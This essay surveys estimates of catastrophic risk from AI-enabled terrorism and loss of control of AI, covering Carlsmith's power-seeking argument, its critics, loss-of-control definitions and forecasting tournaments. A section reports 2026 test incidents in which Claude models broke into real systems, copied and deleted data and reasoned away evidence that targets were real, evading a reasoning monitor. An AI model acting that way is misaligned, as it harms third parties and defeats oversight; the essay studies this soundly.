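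Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because it asked only single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 uses it had identified. A real plotter could keep asking questions. But the test measured only what the models wrote, and the Active Site trial shows that good answers don't necessarily enable a beginner to do the work. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence about the models' safeguards than about how many would-be attackers AI would enable to kill.

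Most of its prompts concerned violence more ordinary than an engineered epidemic. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Conventional attacks are far more common, so this might well save lives, but it would do little to reduce the risk of an attack that kills a million people.

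### The case for gradual change

CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorists usually adopt technology that others have already shown to work, and their simplest methods remain effective. Even the September 11 attacks combined two established tactics, hijacking and suicide terrorism. Glazzard and colleagues add that terrorists have adopted new communication technologies early, from newspapers to social media, but have been much slower to adopt new weapons.

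They also point to earlier false alarms. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, but no one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. Righetti cites a 2005 expert survey that put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. No such mass-scale attack followed, although one outcome can't refute a 50 percent forecast.

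Glazzard and colleagues worry that attention to imaginary catastrophes takes money from measures against the attacks that do happen. This is a fair objection to treating every alarming scenario as urgent, but their evidence concerns what terrorists usually do, while the forecasters are estimating the risk of a kind of attack they expect to be very rare. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the next several years will probably pass without such an attack, as the sceptics predict. CSIS itself accepts that small probabilities of catastrophe "justify sustained vigilance".

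The sceptics' case is stronger when they ask how AI would overcome the practical obstacles. The trial with novices supports their doubts about the models of mid-2025, and repeating it with current models would provide better evidence than another survey. If many more novices succeeded, the long record of failed attempts would be a much weaker guide to future risk, because most of the people who made those attempts had no help from AI.

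### Nine predictions about the first attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

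A prediction is falsifiable if events could prove it wrong. An invented example is "the attackers will have used a model anyone can download." Investigators could check this after an attack, and anyone who had given the prediction a probability could then calculate a Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the prediction comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A prediction without a probability can only be marked right or wrong.

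Scoring would require agreement in advance on what counts as "major" and "AI-enabled". If an attacker asked a chatbot a few questions whose answers were available elsewhere, people could disagree about whether the attack was AI-enabled. If the attacker ran a downloaded model on a private computer, investigators might never learn that AI was involved.

Nine predictions about one attack also provide less evidence than nine about separate events, because a single surprise could make several of them wrong. Since they concern how an attack will happen, we couldn't infer how likely the attack had been even if all nine were correct. The Belfer Center paper might do the most good if developers and governments correct the mistakes in time to prevent an attack, in which case its predictions could never be scored.

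## Estimating the risk of losing control of AI

Righetti's estimate for bioterrorism drew on records of past plots and on counts of people with the right training. Nobody can estimate the risk of a severe loss of control that way, because none has happened. In a 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith said that an AI system working against people's efforts to contain it is a threat "we have basically never faced". The lack of past cases isn't reassuring, since for almost all of history no AI system could have escaped.

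Forecasters usually estimate the risk of a disaster as Righetti did, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Righetti could check some of these probabilities against records, but almost all the probabilities in an estimate for loss of control are forecasters' judgments.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known chain of conditional probabilities. The report, written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, estimates the probability that by 2070 misaligned AI systems will have caused an existential catastrophe by seeking power over people. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal could have a reason to seek it.

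The premises concern what we can call strategic systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand how gaining or keeping power would affect those plans.

In the table, the last two columns show what happens if each of the first five probabilities is ten percentage points lower or higher.

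| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith's figure | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build strategic systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
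| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.8% | 12.0% |

The first three premises together have a probability of about 21 percent (65% × 80% × 40%). Adding the fourth lowers this to 13.5 percent, the fifth to 5.4 percent and the sixth to 5.1 percent.

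Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of only 40 percent because training might remove most of the power-seeking that developers can observe, and testing should reveal many problems before release. He considered the fourth more likely than not because, once faulty but tempting systems exist, less careful companies or governments will probably use them. He gave the fifth a lower probability because people might contain the problem after it has caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but before it defeats humanity.

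A change of ten points per premise moves the result almost sevenfold, from 1.8 to 12 percent. It's hard to see what evidence could justify choosing 40 percent over 50 for the fifth premise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. In the 2022 talk he said that he had become more worried about premises two through five in particular, but hadn't settled on new figures. Adding ten percentage points to each of those four would give 10.4 percent, so doubling the estimate didn't require a large change to any one premise.

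In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future. That figure has no deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it doesn't show how much further the original estimate has risen. He also joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models were involved in the incidents of 2026.

### Whether a chain understates the risk

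In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 percent. Once Trump had cleared four hurdles, the same reasoning implied a 25 percent chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

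Silver had probably been picturing the Trump of 2015 at the later hurdles, but a candidate who had already won four times would be much stronger. Yudkowsky identifies two other common errors. People dislike giving probabilities near 100 percent, so every extra step lowers the result, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, raised all three problems in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain gives every step a 50 percent probability, multiplying six steps gives 1.6 percent and multiplying three gives 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares suspected that much of it came from the method.

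Soares estimated 77 percent using a three-step version of the argument. With six steps, his quick guesses multiplied to 69 percent, so adding steps lowered his result even though he was watching for that effect. But most of the gap between 5 and 77 percent comes from real disagreement. Soares thought there was a 95 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, while Carlsmith gave the equivalent step in the short version 35 percent.

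The objection about other routes is correct, because a chain of premises covers only the catastrophes that satisfy every premise. Someone might, for example, release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was little incentive to. Carlsmith accepts that his estimate is therefore a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two. But in reply to Soares, he argued that nearly any story of an AI takeover includes damage on the way to disempowerment, and that most include hard alignment problems and strong incentives to build such systems. He doubted that the omitted routes accounted for anywhere near half of the risk.

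Carlsmith also defended multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Some predictions do require several things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. It takes skill to choose steps that match how the event would happen. His three-step version gives 4.6 percent, close to the six-step result, though this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

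Soares's comments also included a chain for survival, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If these conditions had probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, humanity's chance of survival would be only 22.5 percent. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. A chain for survival can thus overstate the risk by leaving out routes to safety, just as a chain for disaster can understate it by leaving out routes to disaster. Anyone using the method should therefore build both chains and check whether their probabilities add up to 100 percent.

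Carlsmith partly conceded that the steps are linked. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, alignment is probably hard and institutions have probably responded badly, which makes complete disempowerment more likely. He said he had been considering revising the fifth premise for this reason. Raising its probability from 40 to 80 percent would double the overall estimate.

The objections are good reasons to think that 5 percent was too low given Carlsmith's own views, and he later raised it. They don't establish a figure as high as Soares's. Even people who accept the same six premises disagree about the overall risk. Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall estimates that differed by a factor of about a million, according to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay that proposes a different method.

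### Loss of control as a share of all AI catastrophes

The essay starts with the chance of any AI-related catastrophe and divides it among causes. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so raising the share for loss of control means lowering the share for at least one other cause.

The total came from Metaculus forecasts in May 2023. Forecasters gave a 38 percent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46 percent chance that an AI failure would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened. Multiplying these gives about 17 percent. The essay divides this by a 65 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, and gets a 26 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

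The essay sorts AI catastrophes by four features: how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. For each combination, it estimates how likely loss of control is to be the cause and how likely humanity is to recover.

| If AGI arrives by 2070 | Loss of control | Other AI-related causes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI catastrophes | 35% | 65% |
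| Chance of a catastrophe with no recovery | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Chance of a catastrophe with recovery | 3.3% | 10.9% |

By these figures, loss of control causes about a third of AI catastrophes but nearly half of those from which humanity never recovers. This is one of the few attempts to estimate both on the same terms. The second column is broader than terrorism, though. It covers everything that can go wrong while people keep control, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI has made more likely or worse, whoever starts them.

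The near-tie between 5.7 and 6.0 percent depends on the share of AI catastrophes attributed to each cause, but not on the uncertain total, since halving the total would halve both figures. If loss of control caused 45 percent of AI catastrophes instead of 35, and the chances of recovery stayed the same, the two figures would become 7.4 and 5.1 percent, and loss of control would lead. The essay uses single values without ranges, so readers can't tell from it how likely such a reversal is.

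The total also has problems. Dividing by 65 percent assumes that every AI catastrophe this century would follow the arrival of AGI by 2070, which makes the result too high if some would follow a later arrival or involve less capable systems. More seriously, Metaculus forecasters treated nuclear war and biological disasters as separate causes from AI failure. The essay assigns much of the risk they attributed to AI failure to wars and pandemics that AI makes worse, which many forecasters had probably counted under the other causes. If so, the risk they attributed to AI failure was mostly about AI systems going wrong, and the 35 percent share for loss of control is too low.

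### Three degrees of loss of control

Carlsmith's chain ends in permanent disempowerment, and the essay's first row requires the death of a tenth of humanity. Both are extreme cases of what people call loss of control. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues rated 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

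| Degree | Harm | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold the US government uses for national-level events | Relatively easy |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe possible, such as human extinction | Impossible |

An estimated probability of losing control of AI means little without a specified degree of loss. One expert could, without contradiction, put the chance of at least one deviation in the next ten years at 99 percent, of a bounded loss of control at 10 percent, and of a strict one at 0.5 percent. If asked only how likely AI is to escape human control, this expert could give any of the three figures. The security practitioners' one-in-three estimate may well combine answers about different degrees of loss.

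Published definitions of loss of control differ widely. Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill under which an AI system that acts contrary to its instructions, a common event, can count as a loss of control. A statement by AI safety researchers meeting in Singapore applies the term only when people have "no clear path to regaining control", which has never happened.

Even Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate, which specifies the outcome as human disempowerment, doesn't fit neatly into the table's row for strict loss of control. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, and humanity could lose all its power and still survive, as many animal species have under human dominance.

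### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues give no probability for any degree of loss of control. They argue that society is likely to enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Companies and governments have strong reasons to use AI in areas such as defense and critical infrastructure and to let it act with less supervision, and each decision to do so may be sensible on its own.

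Once society is in that state, either misalignment or a pure malfunction could cause a disaster. An AI system running a power grid might cut off electricity to a city, including its hospitals, because it is pursuing the wrong goal or because it has misread a faulty sensor. Carlsmith's chain of premises covers only misalignment, since it requires AI systems to seek power because of problems with their objectives.

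Stix and colleagues conclude that society is highly likely to face a threat of losing control eventually. This is plausible but weaker than it sounds, because almost any risk that continues for long enough will eventually come true. If the chance of a trigger were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 40 percent. At 0.01 percent a year, it would be about 0.5 percent. The argument doesn't show which of these rates is closer to the truth, or whether the loss of control would be bounded or strict.

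The account is more useful for deciding what to do. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system will never malfunction, but people decide where to use it and what it can access. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, monitoring it closely and preparing emergency plans. They think society would have to maintain these measures indefinitely.

### AI models that broke into real systems

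On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own records and on July 30 reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

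All four happened during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the setup had connected them to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models were also running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products.

| Model | What it did | What its written reasoning showed |
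|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | It repeatedly called its surroundings simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it |
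| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | It concluded that it was using a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realized its mistake |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic instead saw two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

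The change came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's account of what it believed.

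The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on August 4, in which Mythos 5 again took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this time the testers had deliberately given the model access. A faulty setup therefore can't explain the incident. As in Anthropic's tests, the model was running without its safeguards against cyberattacks.

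### What the incidents show about control

The incidents show that a developer can go a long time without knowing what its models are doing. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe, and the company has not found a single root cause.

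Anthropic says the safeguards it ships with released models would have blocked the three main incidents. But one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything in it as not real.

In the terms used by Stix and colleagues, these were deviations. The reported damage was far below that of a national emergency, and nobody had to overcome resistance from a model to end a run. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another, tried to hide what they did or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic has an interest in such findings about its own models, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate with wide access to its records and staff.

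A catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense would require several things these models did not do, above all keeping power after people tried to take it back. The models did gain unauthorized access because it helped with a task, which is a small-scale example of the behavior his argument predicts. But they had been told to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks similar conduct is unlikely in ordinary use. A criminal or terrorist who gave such an order to a model without safeguards would recreate much of the test, and might cause damage nobody had planned.

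The incidents don't supply the missing base rate either. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found seven runs in which a model had broken into a real system, or roughly one per 70 million records. That rate is tiny because few of the records involved both an order to attack and a connection to the real internet. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Neither rate measures how often a future model with broader powers would resist control.

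The incidents can still change the probabilities in a chain of premises. Someone who thinks today's models already count as strategic systems would raise Carlsmith's probability for the first premise from 65 to 100 percent, which increases the overall probability from 5 to 8 percent. If the incidents also led this person to raise the third premise, on the difficulty of building safe systems, from 40 to 60 percent, the overall probability would be 12 percent.

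The fifth premise could instead become less likely, because small failures may frighten people into preventing large ones. In the 2022 talk, Carlsmith's example of a mild warning was an AI system that breaks out of a laboratory and steals cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expected such an event to attract interest, but doubted that interest alone would stop the problem from happening again. During its incident, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number but found none.

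Soares expected even less of a response. He predicted that governments wouldn't ban the riskiest research on viruses, although Covid-19 had cost the world about $10 trillion. Carlsmith pointed to nuclear power, where much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had produced a strong reaction. If the response to the 2026 incidents halved the probability of the fifth premise to 20 percent, the total would fall back from 12 percent to 6.

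Newer models show some improvement, but the problem remains unsolved. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the older Mythos 5. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show what they would do in a real system.

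## Forecasting tournaments on engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe

Righetti and Carlsmith used different deadlines and definitions of a disaster, so their figures for bioterrorism and power-seeking AI aren't directly comparable. In a forecasting tournament, the same people can estimate both risks using one deadline and one death toll. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both thought AI was more likely than an engineered pathogen to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Security practitioners later gave something closer to the opposite order, ranking misuse first. But the tournament had no question about AI-enabled terrorism, and engineered pathogens can also come from armies and laboratories.

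### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, participants at a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal survey about disasters that might happen before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median guesses for eight causes of death, three of which are relevant here.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
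|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Participants thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion. But they thought AI was two and a half times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause human extinction.

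AI overtakes engineered pandemics at higher death tolls because its median probability falls little as the toll rises. For nuclear terrorism, the median probability of extinction is 500 times lower than that of a million deaths. It is 15 times lower for an engineered pandemic and only two times lower for AI. The AI medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are identical, perhaps because participants thought a superintelligent system able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

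Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some may have meant a chance of zero. They also expected familiar biases, such as judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, and the survey collected their guesses without structured discussion.

Only the nuclear row is specifically about terrorists, and "killed by superintelligent AI" leaves open whether a person gave the order.

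### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar and the institute's companion summary of the AI results reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table lists answers from 88 superforecasters.

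Tournaments normally reward accuracy, which is difficult for questions about 2100 and impossible for questions about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued shortly beforehand, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because forecasters learn so slowly whether they were accurate. The institute therefore gave prizes for good written rationales. For questions beyond 2030, it also used "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer, and the best predictors get the highest scores.

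Forecasters went through four stages. They first gave their own probabilities and reasons and later joined teams, where they could argue and revise their forecasts. Each team wrote a shared document with the strongest case for its median forecast, the best reasons for going higher or lower, and the main points still in dispute.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what others think, even when everyone shares the same mistake. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

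### AI ahead of engineered pathogens

These are the median probabilities by 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Outcome | Who answered | Engineered pathogens | AI | AI higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 2.13% | 2.7 |
| Catastrophe | Experts | 3% | 12% | 4 |
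| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.38% | 38 |
| Extinction | Experts | 1% | 3% | 3 |

The superforecasters' rows are the fairer comparison, because largely the same people answered about both dangers. In the experts' rows, biorisk specialists rated pathogens and AI specialists rated AI, so the factor of 4 could partly reflect which field attracts more worried people. However, Williams reports that every type of expert in the tournament, including those who specialized in neither biology nor AI, rated biological risk below the risks from both AI and nuclear weapons.

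Forecasters examined the pathogen figures much less thoroughly than the AI figures. The institute's funders worried that a long debate about how to kill a tenth of humanity with a virus would produce dangerous ideas, so the institute asked about pathogens in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without collecting written reasons. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the earlier survey and seven answered the later one, which supplied the figures in the table. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so each of the two expert figures for pathogens is one person's answer.

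Like the Oxford participants, the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than an engineered pandemic to end in human extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives about one in six for AI and one in 80 for engineered pathogens. But the two groups disagreed about which catastrophe was more likely. The Oxford participants ranked the pandemic first at a billion deaths, while the superforecasters ranked AI first at a similar threshold, a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Opinion may have shifted as AI improved, or the 2022 forecasters may have been different sorts of people from the Oxford participants.

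Superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above both engineered pandemics and AI, giving them a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice their figure for AI. But when the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters gave more to nuclear weapons than to AI only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and then only in the survey after the tournament. They seem to have thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but more neglected.

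### The terrorists' share

The tournament's closest questions to terrorism asked how many attacks with biological weapons there would be by 2050.

| Expected number of attacks by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups, at least 1,000 deaths | 1 | 2 |
| States, at least 1,000 deaths | 1 | 1.4 |
| Non-state groups, at least 100,000 deaths | 0.038 | 0 |
| States, at least 100,000 deaths | 0.15 | 0 |

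Spread over 28 years, 0.038 attacks is about 0.14 percent a year. That is very close to Righetti's 0.15 percent for epidemics from lone attackers without extra help from AI, though his epidemics could be smaller. The superforecasters expected states to carry out about four-fifths of the largest attacks. If that share also holds for attacks that kill hundreds of millions, terrorists account for only a small part of the 0.8 percent for engineered pathogens, and the forecast risk from AI exceeds the risk from terrorism by much more than it exceeds the risk from engineered pathogens in general.

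The teams attributed the low numbers for terrorists to the difficulty of biological weapons and the availability of simpler ones, much as CSIS later did. Some forecasters replied that a group that wants to kill everyone doesn't need a weapon it can aim, and that technology could remove the other obstacles. These forecasts predate the wide use of language models and don't separate attacks with AI's help from attacks without it.

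The experts' estimates of zero look odd next to the 3 percent chance they gave that an engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity. Laboratory accidents and attacks after 2050 could each account for part of that risk. Williams suggests that experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. Or they may have been thinking of a route that the attack questions didn't cover, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen.

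That last possibility further complicates the comparison. Teams that discussed AI said it might kill so many people with bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots or attacks on supply chains. Both the AI estimate and the pathogen estimate can therefore include an engineered pandemic caused by AI. Adding the two estimates would count some disasters twice, as with the overlapping MIT categories.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagreed

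Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for both dangers. The AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters', and the biorisk experts' median for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was nearly four times the superforecasters'. The institute's announcement of the results describes AI as the subject of greatest disagreement, which is true in percentage points. In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about extinction from engineered pathogens, for which the experts' figure was a hundred times the superforecasters'.

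Four months of argument did little to close these gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

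The tournament's format may also be partly responsible. In comments on the post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants recall waiting days for replies from teammates they knew only by username, and finding that others' notes were hasty. One wished there had been calls where people could examine their assumptions. According to another commenter, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

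Much of the disagreement had little to do with AI in particular. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) extends this pattern to a type of catastrophe that seems to have nothing to do with AI. The third of forecasters most worried about AI gave that catastrophe a 0.14 percent chance by 2100, and the least worried third gave it 0.01 percent. The paper concludes that the specialists are probably too pessimistic in general. Many resolved forecasts would have corrected superforecasters who were too optimistic in general, and the superforecasters had heard the specialists' arguments by the end of the tournament.

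This is only weak support for the superforecasters, though, because their record comes from questions that resolve within about two years.

Recruitment may also explain part of the gap. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The institute had looked for experts partly at organizations that work on existential risk. Williams warns against treating the biorisk group as typical of the field.

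Tiny probabilities are also hard to state. When the institute surveyed the public, switching from percentages to odds ("1 in so many") lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. Superforecasters are more used to such numbers, but nobody has tested how much the wording affects them. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was 38 times higher for AI than for pathogens, which they put at 0.01 percent. If they had meant 0.1 percent, the AI estimate would be only about four times higher.

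### How the short-run forecasts fared

The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and are best read as a record of what people believed then. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened.

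| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but this doesn't show that they are right about catastrophe. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. The typical forecaster in either group was no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

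Underestimating AI probably lowered the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk. After the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. But better AI could also help people design pathogens, and the institute asked no matching question about that. Faster AI progress than expected is a reason to raise the estimates for both AI catastrophe and engineered pandemics, and the tournament can't show which should rise more.

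### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time, and reported the outcome in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned that it would. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

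Participants had to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and picks an event they consider 20 percent likely. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average 25 percent, because anyone who expects their estimate to fall should lower it now. In a good crux, the two possible estimates are far apart and neither answer is nearly certain.

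One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this only about a 1 percent chance, but said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. The concerned group would be somewhat less worried if there were no such finding by 2030. Even so, the institute calculated that the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned forecaster by only about 1.2 points. The 2026 break-outs would not settle the question by themselves, since no model resisted when people ended a run.

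By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed this to the attention politicians and the public paid to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The sceptics' arguments apparently had little effect. Both groups could summarize each other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining disagreement well, and the earlier tournament's poor format can't fully explain the stalemate there either.

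The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed mostly about how quickly AI would change the world. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

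The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Besides loss of control, these figures cover extinction through misuse and a collapse in human well-being through misuse or accidents.

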